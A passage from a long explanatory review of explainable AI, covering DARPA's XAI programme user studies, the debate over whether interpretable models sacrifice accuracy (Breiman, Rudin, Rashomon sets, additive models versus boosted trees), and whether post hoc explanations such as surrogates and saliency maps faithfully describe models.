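| Without explanation | The team's new system | Switched off | 76% |
| Partial explanation | The team's new system | Some parts left out | 77% |
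| With explanation | The team's new system | Complete | 80% |

The new system with explanations scores ten points higher than the old one. Turning the explanations off lowers its score by only four points, so the other six come from something else, such as a more accurate model.

The partial condition shows which parts of an explanation matter. For example, the complete version might be a saliency map and a sentence, and the partial version the map alone. If the map adds one point and the sentence adds another three, the sentence might still have no effect without the map, so a careful team would also test the sentence alone.

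None of these conditions includes a well-written explanation unrelated to the model's decision. If analysts sorted the clips just as well with such an explanation, the four points would not come from understanding the model. They might come from looking at each clip for longer.

The Naval Research Laboratory prepared this framework with IHMC's help, but in the first phase the teams used it as a template for their own experiments, so the people who had built an explanation also tested it.

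### The totals and lessons DARPA reported

In his slides of July 2021, Turek puts the number of participants across the programme at 12,700. About 10,800 of them, or 85 per cent, worked through the experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A research team guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call.

Turek lists the lessons without giving effect sizes or the number of studies behind each. He cites a May 2019 report on the first-phase evaluations, so it is unclear how much the later rounds contributed to the lessons.

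The first lesson is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that only give decisions. Like the MYCIN group's survey of physicians, this finding is about what people like.

Turek reports that explanations improve performance only when the task is difficult enough. If analysts can see at a glance that a clip shows two trucks loading, a team that tests its explanations on such clips will find no benefit, however good the explanations are.

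He also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases. This makes sense, because a user who follows a correct system will be correct too. Suppose a system labels 90 of 100 clips correctly. An analyst who always agrees with it gets 90 right. If explanations help her catch four of its ten mistakes, she gets 94, but if they also lead her to reject five correct labels, she gets only 89. An experiment that counts only the mistakes she catches would not measure this loss.

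Turek notes that the effort of reading an explanation can lower performance. He adds that measures can change over time, which supports the psychologists' advice to take them repeatedly.

One project in the slides concerns detecting "poisoned" classifiers, which is hard even for specialists. Someone has tampered with the training of these classifiers so that they can give wrong answers whenever a trigger appears, such as a small coloured patch. Turek says that a person using Carnegie Mellon's explanation tool detected them better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone. The comparison does not include a person without the tool, so some of the advantage may come from the person rather than the tool. Also, the user here is a developer checking a model, not an end user in DARPA's sense.

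Large unsupervised studies of crowd workers are a cheap way to compare two versions of an explanation, and they can detect differences too small to show up among 20 people. They are much less informative about DARPA's analyst, an expert who often has an opinion before reading the system's and who may work with the same system for months. Crowd workers also lose little if they are wrong. Adding thousands more of them makes the result more precise, but it does not make it apply any better to analysts. And researchers cannot interrupt crowd workers to ask what puzzled them, as Swartout could in his informal trials.

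### Oregon State: better descriptions but not better predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran one of the supervised experiments, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They invited 124 people to two-hour sessions in a laboratory at Oregon State University and excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI.

The participants watched an agent play a simple war game of the researchers' own design. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies suffered damage. Each participant first predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did. What else they saw depended on their group:

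- One group saw no explanation.
- A second saw saliency maps, which marked the objects whose health, size or other properties most affected the agent's estimates.
- A third saw "reward bars", a chart of the decomposed rewards the agent expected from each possible attack.
- A fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

These four groups cover three of DARPA's conditions, since the maps alone and the bars alone are both partial explanations. The study did not include the remaining condition, the older baseline system. All four groups watched the same agent make the same moves, so any differences in their results should come from the explanations, apart from the effects of chance and of variation between sessions.

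At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 per cent for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small additions for subtler points and deductions for errors. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (*p* = 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in 200 experiments). Neither kind of explanation significantly improved scores by itself.

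People learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. This fault was left over from training, when the agent had tried random moves and sometimes hit its allies. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, ten had seen the saliency maps.

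The predictions were much less encouraging, and no group got better at them during the session. At four of the 14 decision points, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At three decision points, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best.

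Some participants who had both the maps and the bars tried to take everything into account. One participant said it was confusing to work out the main factor from the two together. People without explanations could rely on a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy, and a simple rule was enough at those three points.

The time records show the same burden. At every decision point, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what the maps and the bars each added alone. People who had both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

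So the explanations helped people describe the agent better but not predict it better, the kind of result Hoffman and colleagues had warned about. This may be partly because participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so they had to work out a general pattern from explanations of earlier decisions. DARPA's drone operator has to do the same when she plans the next flight. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on request, so that people who need help can get it without overloading everyone else. They also caution that the results may not hold for more complex games, or for people who have more than eight minutes per decision and more than 14 decisions to learn from.

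### Rutgers: eight doctors and a collapsed lung

The Rutgers project with GE Healthcare tested Bayesian Teaching on people much closer to DARPA's idea of an end user. For *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) recruited seven radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) and one medical student. The AI system was a neural network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

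In the first part, each participant judged eight X-rays. For each one, they gave their own diagnosis and then looked at four training images that the method had selected. These were always one correct "yes" from the network, one correct "no", one false alarm and one missed case, each with a saliency map. They then saw a saliency map of the original X-ray and predicted the network's diagnosis. On average, they were right about six times out of eight, compared with four expected from guessing.

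Folke and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked, but they had no condition without explanations, so nobody knows how many predictions the same doctors would have got right unaided. Statistical analysis did show that the doctors were not simply assuming that the network agreed with them.

The saliency maps are a bigger difficulty. They show the network's estimate of the probability that each pixel belongs to a collapsed lung, and the program calculates its yes-or-no answer from those same estimates. The maps are therefore faithful, but they also make the prediction test rather easy, because a doctor who sees a large bright area can guess that the answer is yes without learning anything from the four examples. In Oregon State's test, by contrast, people had to predict before they saw any explanation of the decision.

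In the second part, which tested appropriate reliance, the doctors saw the network's answers for 16 more X-rays and decided whether to certify the network for similar images.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 46 | 18 |
| Network wrong | 25 | 39 |

The doctors certified the network in 72 per cent of the cases where it was right and 39 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they trusted it more when it was accurate. For half of the X-rays they saw only the saliency map, without the selected examples, and this made no reliable difference. In the team's earlier work with ordinary images and non-experts, examples had helped users recognise when the AI was right. The doctors may have needed the examples less, or eight people may have been too few to show an effect.

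The doctors mostly certified the network when they agreed with its diagnosis. In 16 of the 25 cases where they wrongly certified it, they gave agreement as a reason, so they had apparently made the same mistake as the network. Because radiologists can check a diagnosis against their own reading of the X-ray, they might have distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones almost as well without an explanation.

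The doctors' written comments are better evidence that the explanations helped. Some doctors refused to certify a correct answer because the map showed that the network had relied on the wrong part of the image. Others had noticed that the network did badly on certain patients, such as those who had undergone lung surgery, and would not certify it for similar images even when its answer was correct. DARPA hoped for this kind of judgement, which a satisfaction score would not have recorded.

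Folke and colleagues also chose the X-rays so that the network was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough mistakes to study. The network is about 90 per cent accurate on its usual data, so a doctor in a hospital would see far fewer mistakes and might pay less attention to each explanation.

### Berkeley: a car that takes advice

Berkeley's team asked whether people would trust a driving system more if they could read its explanations and also correct it. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that learns general advice during training, such as to slow down when the road is wet. One part describes the scene in words ("The road is wet"), a second turns the description into a command ("Slow down"), and a third plans the car's path for the next three seconds. The user can read the description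 and see which objects the model relied on.

Earlier work had suggested that advice improves the driving itself. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), models that received advice imitated human drivers more closely than models that didn't. That method needed a person to give advice during the drive, whereas the 2020 model learns the rules beforehand.

For the test of trust, Kim and colleagues recruited only 20 people online, all with some driving experience, according to the *Supplemental Material* to the 2020 paper. Ten watched a simulated car with no explanations. The other ten watched it with explanations, and also saw how it behaved before and after it received advice such as "the light is red". Everyone explained why the system had failed, stated how confident they were in their answer, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

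Kim and colleagues report that advice can increase trust, and Turek lists this among the programme's main lessons, saying that advice improves trust "significantly beyond explanations alone". But the study design can't separate the effect of being able to give advice from the effect of the advice on the driving. The participants were explaining a failure, so if the car then stopped at the red light after someone had told it the light was red, they had good reason to rate it higher, whether or not they cared about being able to advise it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a car that improved by the same amount without advice.

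A rating from 1 to 5 also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), another Berkeley study, sets a stricter standard. It compares a better and a worse policy for steering a simulated car on a highway, and shows people how each one acts in critical states, the moments when the choice of action matters most. The researchers measured trust by ratings and by how often people chose to take control from the car. They counted trust as appropriate only if people trusted the better policy more on both measures. A technique that raised trust in both policies equally would fail this test but would look successful on a simple trust rating.

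## Whether accuracy has to be given up for interpretability

Statisticians debated the conflict between accuracy and interpretability well before DARPA drew its chart. In the best-known statement of it, *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) urged his colleagues to judge models by how well they predict new cases, and he accepted the consequence: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better.

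Much of Breiman's evidence came from comparing single decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of questions that split the cases into smaller groups. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and as he left he heard one judge say he had known that District N was dragging its feet. In a random forest, 50 or 100 trees vote on the answer. Breiman gave the single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and the forest an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

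| Data set | Errors by a single tree | Errors by a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest made fewer mistakes on all ten of Breiman's data sets, and less than half as many on several, but on the diabetes data the difference was barely one percentage point. Breiman advised people to find the most accurate model first and then try to understand it. DARPA's model induction follows the same order.

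### What the mathematics guarantees

Suppose *F* is the set of all the models a bank could use and *S* is the smaller set that a loan officer can follow. Let *R*(*f*) be the expected error of a model *f* on new applicants. Every model in *S* is also in *F*, so

min over *f* in *S* of *R*(*f*) ≥ min over *f* in *F* of *R*(*f*).

In other words, the best interpretable model can't beat the best model of any kind. This part of the trade-off is certain, but it says very little, because the two sides may be equal. It also concerns the best model in each set, which a bank with limited records is unlikely to find. What the bank gets is a trained model *f̂*, and

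*R*(*f̂*) = (lowest error in the set) + (extra error from choosing with limited data).

The extra error tends to be larger for a more flexible set, because a flexible model can fit accidents in the records.

Suppose a bank has three branches and its applicants have either low or high debts, which makes six equally common combinations. The flexible method can give each combination its own answer. The simple method uses only debts, so it gives one answer for low debts and one for high. Both learn from just six past loans, one of each combination, and choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

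In case A, 20 per cent of people with low debts and 80 per cent of people with high debts default, whichever branch they use. Case B is the same, except that 80 per cent of people with low debts at the third branch default.

| | Best possible error | Average error after training on six loans |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, flexible method | 20% | 32% |
| Case A, debts only | 20% | 26% |
| Case B, flexible method | 20% | 32% |
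| Case B, debts only | 30% | 36% |

The flexible method copies the outcome of the single loan it has for each combination. That loan is untypical 20 per cent of the time, so its error is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent. In case A, the simple method uses the majority outcome of three loans, which is untypical only 10.4 per cent of the time, so its error is 0.104 × 0.8 + 0.896 × 0.2, or about 26 per cent.

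The simple rule therefore wins in case A until the bank has collected many more loans, when both methods approach 20 per cent. In case B it loses from the start, and more data makes the gap wider. The bank doesn't know which case it is in, so it has to train both and test them on other loans. (A table of six combinations is easy to read, of course. With 46 yes-or-no facts it would need about 70 trillion rows.)

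### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, of Duke University, is the best-known critic of the trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, and argues that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. This is compatible with the inequality above, because she claims that the gap is usually small for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and number of arrests, rather than pixels or sound.

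She draws partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included engineers' free-text notes and accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, noticed mistakes in the data or in their own assumptions, and tried again. The most accurate models they found were sparse, meaning they used only a few facts. A benchmark on a fixed data set doesn't measure this kind of gain. A team with an opaque model could also clean its data, but it would have fewer hints about where to look.

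Some of Rudin's other reasons concern how a model is used in practice. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to weigh that alongside the score, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A long questionnaire also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, independently, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). She also argues that post hoc explanations mislead people about the model, which is a separate issue from accuracy.

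Rudin admits that interpretable models take more work. To find a short and accurate set of rules, the computer has to minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose three rules misclassify 33 per cent of cases and five rules misclassify 32 per cent. The totals are 0.36 and 0.37, so the computer keeps the three. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older programs, including the one behind Breiman's single trees, add conditions one at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point, and then remove unhelpful ones in the same way. They may end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS, a program by Rudin and colleagues, uses mathematical shortcuts to exclude most lists without examining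 them, and can prove that its answer is the best.

Companies also have little reason to look for interpretable models, since it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that governments could forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder measure, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

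She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box. But she uses "interpretable" broadly, describing a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with light constraints, such as a risk score that must rise as one input rises. A lightly constrained model could meet her definition and still leave a loan officer unable to work out how it reached any of its decisions.

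### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from another of Breiman's observations, that very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. An analyst who wants an equation that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many will give equations with nearly the same error. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from different starting values and got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

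Researchers now call the collection of good models the *Rashomon set*. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as the models whose training error is below a threshold. If *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f* on the training data and *f*\* is the best model, the set is

{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*},

where *ε* is the margin that somebody is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in *F* that belong to the set.

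A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model because it offers so many chances for one. Suppose, for illustration, that *F* has a million models, of which 1,000 are interpretable, and that 1 per cent of all the models are good. If goodness were unrelated to simplicity, about ten interpretable models would be good, and the chance that none was would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 23,000. If only ten of the million models were good, the chance that at least one of them was interpretable would be about 1 per cent. But goodness and simplicity may well be related. For photographs, every model simple enough to understand may be a bad one, however many good models there are. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a good interpretable model in some fields, but doesn't guarantee one.

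Noise in the data enlarges the set, partly because it shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 per cent of cases and another about 20 per cent, but 30 per cent of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random. Measured against these records, the models' error rates are 34 and 38 per cent. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four, so with a margin of five points both models are now in the set.

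In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that when outcomes are noisy, flexible models do badly on data they have not seen, so analysts restrict themselves to a simpler class, in which good models make up a larger share. Semenova and colleagues say this helps explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for tabular data from criminal justice, healthcare and lending. Whether a person is arrested again depends on many things that no questionnaire records, so a complicated formula can add little. This fits Breiman's diabetes data too, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time.

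Nobody can list every good model for a realistic problem, so *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests starting with an easy test, which is to run several standard methods. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set of good models may be large, and it may be worth the extra effort to search it for an interpretable one.

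Breiman and Rudin draw opposite lessons from the Rashomon effect. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), Breiman used it against statisticians who thought their equation described how nature produced the data, since an equally good equation might describe a different process. Rudin welcomes the choice of models because an expert can pick the one that makes most sense. Both points seem right, but together they are awkward for the refused loan applicant, because the bank may be able to show her an accurate model that she can follow completely, while another model, equally accurate and readable, would have approved her.

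### Three rules against COMPAS, and a credit contest

Rudin's most striking example is a rule list that CORELS produced in under a minute from the Broward County data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
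- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin says, without giving percentages, that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Defendants could check the list's rules themselves and argue, for instance, about whether being a young man should count against anyone.

The comparison is strong evidence against buying a secret score for this purpose, but weak evidence about the trade-off. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. The rule list therefore matched a model that was secret but probably not too complex to follow. COMPAS is also not very accurate, so it was not hard to match. Rudin cites more relevant studies in which standard machine-learning methods and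 interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

Another program, RiskSLIM, produces scores that a person can add up on paper. Its model for arrest within three years of release has five items. One adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and another subtracts a point for being 40 or over. If the total is *s*, the estimated risk is 1 / (1 + *e*^(1 − *s*)). A 22-year-old who scores only on the first two has 2 points and an estimated risk of 73.1 per cent, while someone with no points has an estimated risk of 26.9 per cent. Doctors have long built such scores by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items by hand, and RiskSLIM proved useful for that job.

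The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge of 2018, run by the credit-scoring company FICO, was closer to a fair contest. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, in which each group of facts adds to the score separately, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable and opaque models did equally well on these data, but she again gives no figures, and her own team took part.

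### Additive models against boosted trees and networks

Larger comparisons mostly use additive models that include pairs of features, like the pneumonia GA2M. The best known is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It is usually compared with boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common methods on 20 data sets, which took 68,500 training runs. Five of the common methods were opaque, and the other two were decision trees and linear or logistic regression. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, though this doesn't rule out a small average loss of accuracy.

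A review of earlier studies, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It covered 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 data sets. The original researchers declared the network better in 27 per cent of cases and the additive model better in 19 per cent, and in most of the rest they gave no clear verdict. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the reported scores, they found no consistent winner, although networks tended to do better with more records and more facts per record. The review can't settle how additive models compare with modern deep networks, because most of the data sets and networks were small. The median data set had 1,400 records and seven facts per record, and 70 per cent of the networks whose depth was reported had only one hidden layer.

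Two comparisons from 2026 use stronger competitors. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* tested six methods on 40 data sets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, a difference few users would notice. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues added a new additive model with pairwise interactions to a benchmark of 300 data sets. Without being tuned for each data set, it came 7th of 32 methods at sorting cases into classes and 11th of 29 at predicting quantities. They describe both results as in the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it.

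The *TabArena* benchmark is less favourable. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten contests for every one lost. "Possible improvement" in the table is how much the error would fall, on average, if one switched from a given method to the best one for each data set.

| Method, tuned and combined into an ensemble | Elo | Possible improvement |
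|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM (additive with pairs) | 1292 | 14.4% |

The figures from *TabArena* (2025) imply that LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four data sets out of five. Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, so a method that always loses narrowly gets a low rating. The last column shows that the EBM's losses were moderate rather than narrow. Where an EBM misclassified 10 per cent of cases, the best alternative would typically have misclassified about 8.6 per cent. The choice of data sets and the amount of tuning may explain why the EBM came so much closer to LightGBM in the 40-data-set study.

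The opaque methods have also improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabFM* (2026) presents one that won most of its comparisons against each rival on TabArena, including tuned boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on TabArena's 51 data sets, with models of this type at the top. Developers of such models produced both results, and Elo ratings from different editions are not comparable. Even so, the gap between the best interpretable model and the best model of any kind has probably grown since 2025.

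The type of interpretable model also makes a great difference. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven data sets on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932. Anyone who tried only logistic regression on that second set would have concluded that an interpretable model had to be far less accurate.

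Additive models perform worse where high-order interactions dominate, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on. Knowing the positions of one or two switches doesn't help predict whether it will fail, so a model that adds up the effects of single variables and pairs can do no better than guess. Tabular data rarely follows this kind of pattern, which is why additive models do as well on it as they do.

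All these scores come from test data that resemble the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues also ran a harsher test. They cut a connected region out of each data set, choosing one that other models predicted poorly, and tested their additive model and LightGBM on cases from that region. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. On data about the strength of concrete, *R*² fell by 0.19 for the additive model and by 0.46 for LightGBM. It fell less for the additive model on 18 of the 22 data sets they kept for the comparison.

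Two data sets account for over 60 per cent of the average advantage of 0.25, which makes that figure less reliable. An advantage for smooth curves is still plausible, because they continue sensibly into a gap in the data, while trees repeat the last value they learned. A hospital that receives unfamiliar patients might therefore get better predictions from a model that scored slightly lower in the original test.

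### Images, speech and language

For photographs and recordings, there is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One pixel or one instant of sound means nothing by itself, so there are no meaningful facts to put into a rule list, and the model has to build its own. Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters much more in these fields and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. The trade-off already appeared in Breiman's 2001 results on digits, where a single tree misread 17.1 per cent, a forest 6.2 per cent and a neural network that engineers had adapted to the task 5.1 per cent. For translating text or answering questions in ordinary language, no model that a person can follow comes close to the accuracy of large neural networks.

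Researchers have tried to make part of such a network readable. Rudin's colleagues built one that identifies birds using prototypes, which are pieces of training photographs that the network selects during training as typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares a new photograph with these pieces and chooses the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. The user can see the matching pieces side by side. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder to train. The comparison still takes place in a deep network, so a user can see that the network rated two throats as similar, but not whether the rating depended on their colour, their texture or the light.

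*Concept bottleneck models* instead work in two stages. A network first estimates a list of concepts that people have named, and a second, usually simple, model bases the answer only on those estimates. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be the width of the joint space and the presence of bony spurs, and the answer might be a grade for arthritis. If a doctor sees a spur that the model failed to detect, she can correct that concept and get a new grade.

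The bottleneck is a restriction of the kind in the inequality above. It doesn't reduce accuracy if the concepts contain everything in the image that matters to the answer. But if two species of bird share every feature on the list, the final model can't distinguish them. When Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020, their models graded knee X-rays about as well as ordinary networks but were somewhat worse at identifying birds. Later versions use a language model to propose the concepts, which avoids labelling them by hand. In 2023, one by Oikarinen and colleagues correctly classified about 72 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary network. These results suggest a loss of a few percentage points on hard tasks and little or none where experts know the right concepts, though this varies with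 the list.

Some of the models that appear to lose no accuracy are slightly less interpretable than they seem. If the first network passes on a number such as 0.83 instead of a plain "yes", training can use the decimals to carry information that has nothing to do with the named concept. The accuracy then recovers, but "spur: 0.83" no longer means quite what the doctor thinks it does. The first network also remains opaque, so she can see which concepts it found but not how it found them.

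### Models that are readable only in form

A judge can use a list of three rules but not one of 3,000, even though both have the same form. The additive models that do so well on tabular data can also be too long. In the study of 40 data sets, the EBMs that nearly matched LightGBM had an average complexity of 2,278 on the real data, by the study's own measure. The study's more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC (on a scale of 100), so some accuracy is still lost when a model has to be short.

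Dimitriadis and colleagues' model includes a term for every pair of facts. For the 46 facts in the pneumonia study, it would need 46 curves and 1,035 heat maps, whereas Caruana and colleagues used 56 terms. Some of the model's curves also bend sharply where there are no data, and a reader could easily mistake such a bend for a discovery.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, likewise complains that the heat maps of EBMs and similar models have contours too irregular and jumps too sudden for an expert to check against what she knows. He restricts every heat map to a single smooth hill, which may be steeper on one side. On six data sets, the resulting model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with pairs. The small remaining loss of accuracy is perhaps worth accepting for a model that somebody could check.

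Producing short models also takes more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. The extra time hardly matters to a bank that trains one model a year.

Some uses don't require a small model. Rudin points out that a bank could have hundreds of separate grounds for refusal and still give each rejected applicant a short, exact reason, because any one ground is enough. The reason might be a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. A regulator who wants to know how the bank treats people in general still has to read all the grounds.

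### What remains of DARPA's chart

Rudin objects that DARPA's chart was not based on data, and that it would hardly be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Both objections are correct, although DARPA labelled the chart notional.

The chart still correctly places deep networks at the top left for images, speech and language, where they are far more accurate than other models and hard to understand. Breiman's results also support placing random forests above single trees in accuracy. For tabular data, however, accuracy does not fall steadily as interpretability rises. Additive models with pairwise interactions are much easier to interpret than boosted trees and only a little less accurate, though the gap depends on the benchmark. The newest foundation models for tabular data would add another point at the top left, with high accuracy and low interpretability.

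The horizontal axis, interpretability, is still the weakest part of the chart. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. The chart gives each technique a single position, although a decision tree with five conditions is easier to read than one with 200. Each technique would need to be shown as a range, with a separate chart for each kind of data.

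In DARPA's chosen problems, an analyst works with video and an operator with a drone that learns from simulated flights, so concentrating on neural networks was reasonable, and giving them up would have reduced accuracy, as the agency feared. Credit scores, risk scores in court and most hospital admissions rely on tabular data instead. For these, it is usually better to start by training an interpretable model and measuring how much accuracy it loses, if any.

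## Whether explanations describe what the model really does

The most accurate models for photographs, speech and language can be explained only post hoc, and Rudin argues that such explanations can never be completely faithful to the model.

### A surrogate that agrees nine times out of ten

Rudin's argument concerns surrogates, the simple models that imitate opaque ones. A surrogate that always gave the same output as the opaque model could replace it. So if people still need the opaque model, the surrogate must disagree with it in some cases, and in those cases the explanation is wrong. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, and someone who can't tell which ones has reason to distrust all of them and the model too.

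A figure of 90 per cent can hide a lot. Suppose a bank's neural network decides on 1,000 applications, and the bank explains the decisions with a simple rule about debts:

| | Network refuses | Network approves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule refuses | 60 | 60 |
| Rule approves | 40 | 840 |

The rule and the network agree on 900 of the 1,000 applications. But the network refused only 100 people, and the rule would have approved 40 of them, so it can't explain those 40 refusals. A rule that approved everyone would also agree with the network 90 per cent of the time, but it would explain none of the refusals.

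The loan officer can identify those 40 people because she can see both outputs. The 60 whom both the rule and the network refuse are a bigger problem, because the rule is based on their debts but the network may have used their postcodes, and nothing in the table would show this.

Rudin regards this as the more important misconception, and illustrates it with predictions of rearrest. Most such models use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, but not race itself. A surrogate could therefore match their predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts an arrest because someone is black. In her view, ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's counts of wrongly rated defendants, which describe the results of the scores and not how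 they were calculated. She suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Her first argument works best against a surrogate meant to represent the whole model, whereas LIME's formula only has to match the model near one case. A partial account can also be enough for some purposes. LIME's list of words for the newsgroup classifier left out a great deal, but it drew attention to "Posting", and anyone could then delete that word and see whether the output changed. One confirmed fault is enough reason to repair a classifier, but a list of sensible words would be much weaker evidence that the classifier was sound, because the fault might be in what the list leaves out.

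*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a similarly practical view, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. This seems a fair reply to Rudin, provided someone states what the explanation is for and tests whether it serves that purpose. Explanations have done poorly in several such tests.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

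A saliency map tends to look right when it outlines the object in the picture. But an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, produces very similar images without using a trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore tested whether popular kinds of map depended on the network they were supposed to explain (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018).

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. By the end, this had erased everything the network had learned, so a map that still looks the same can't be describing what the network learned.

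In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images. Its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. They point out that if somebody assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, we could learn nothing from those explanations about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

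| Method | What the map shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
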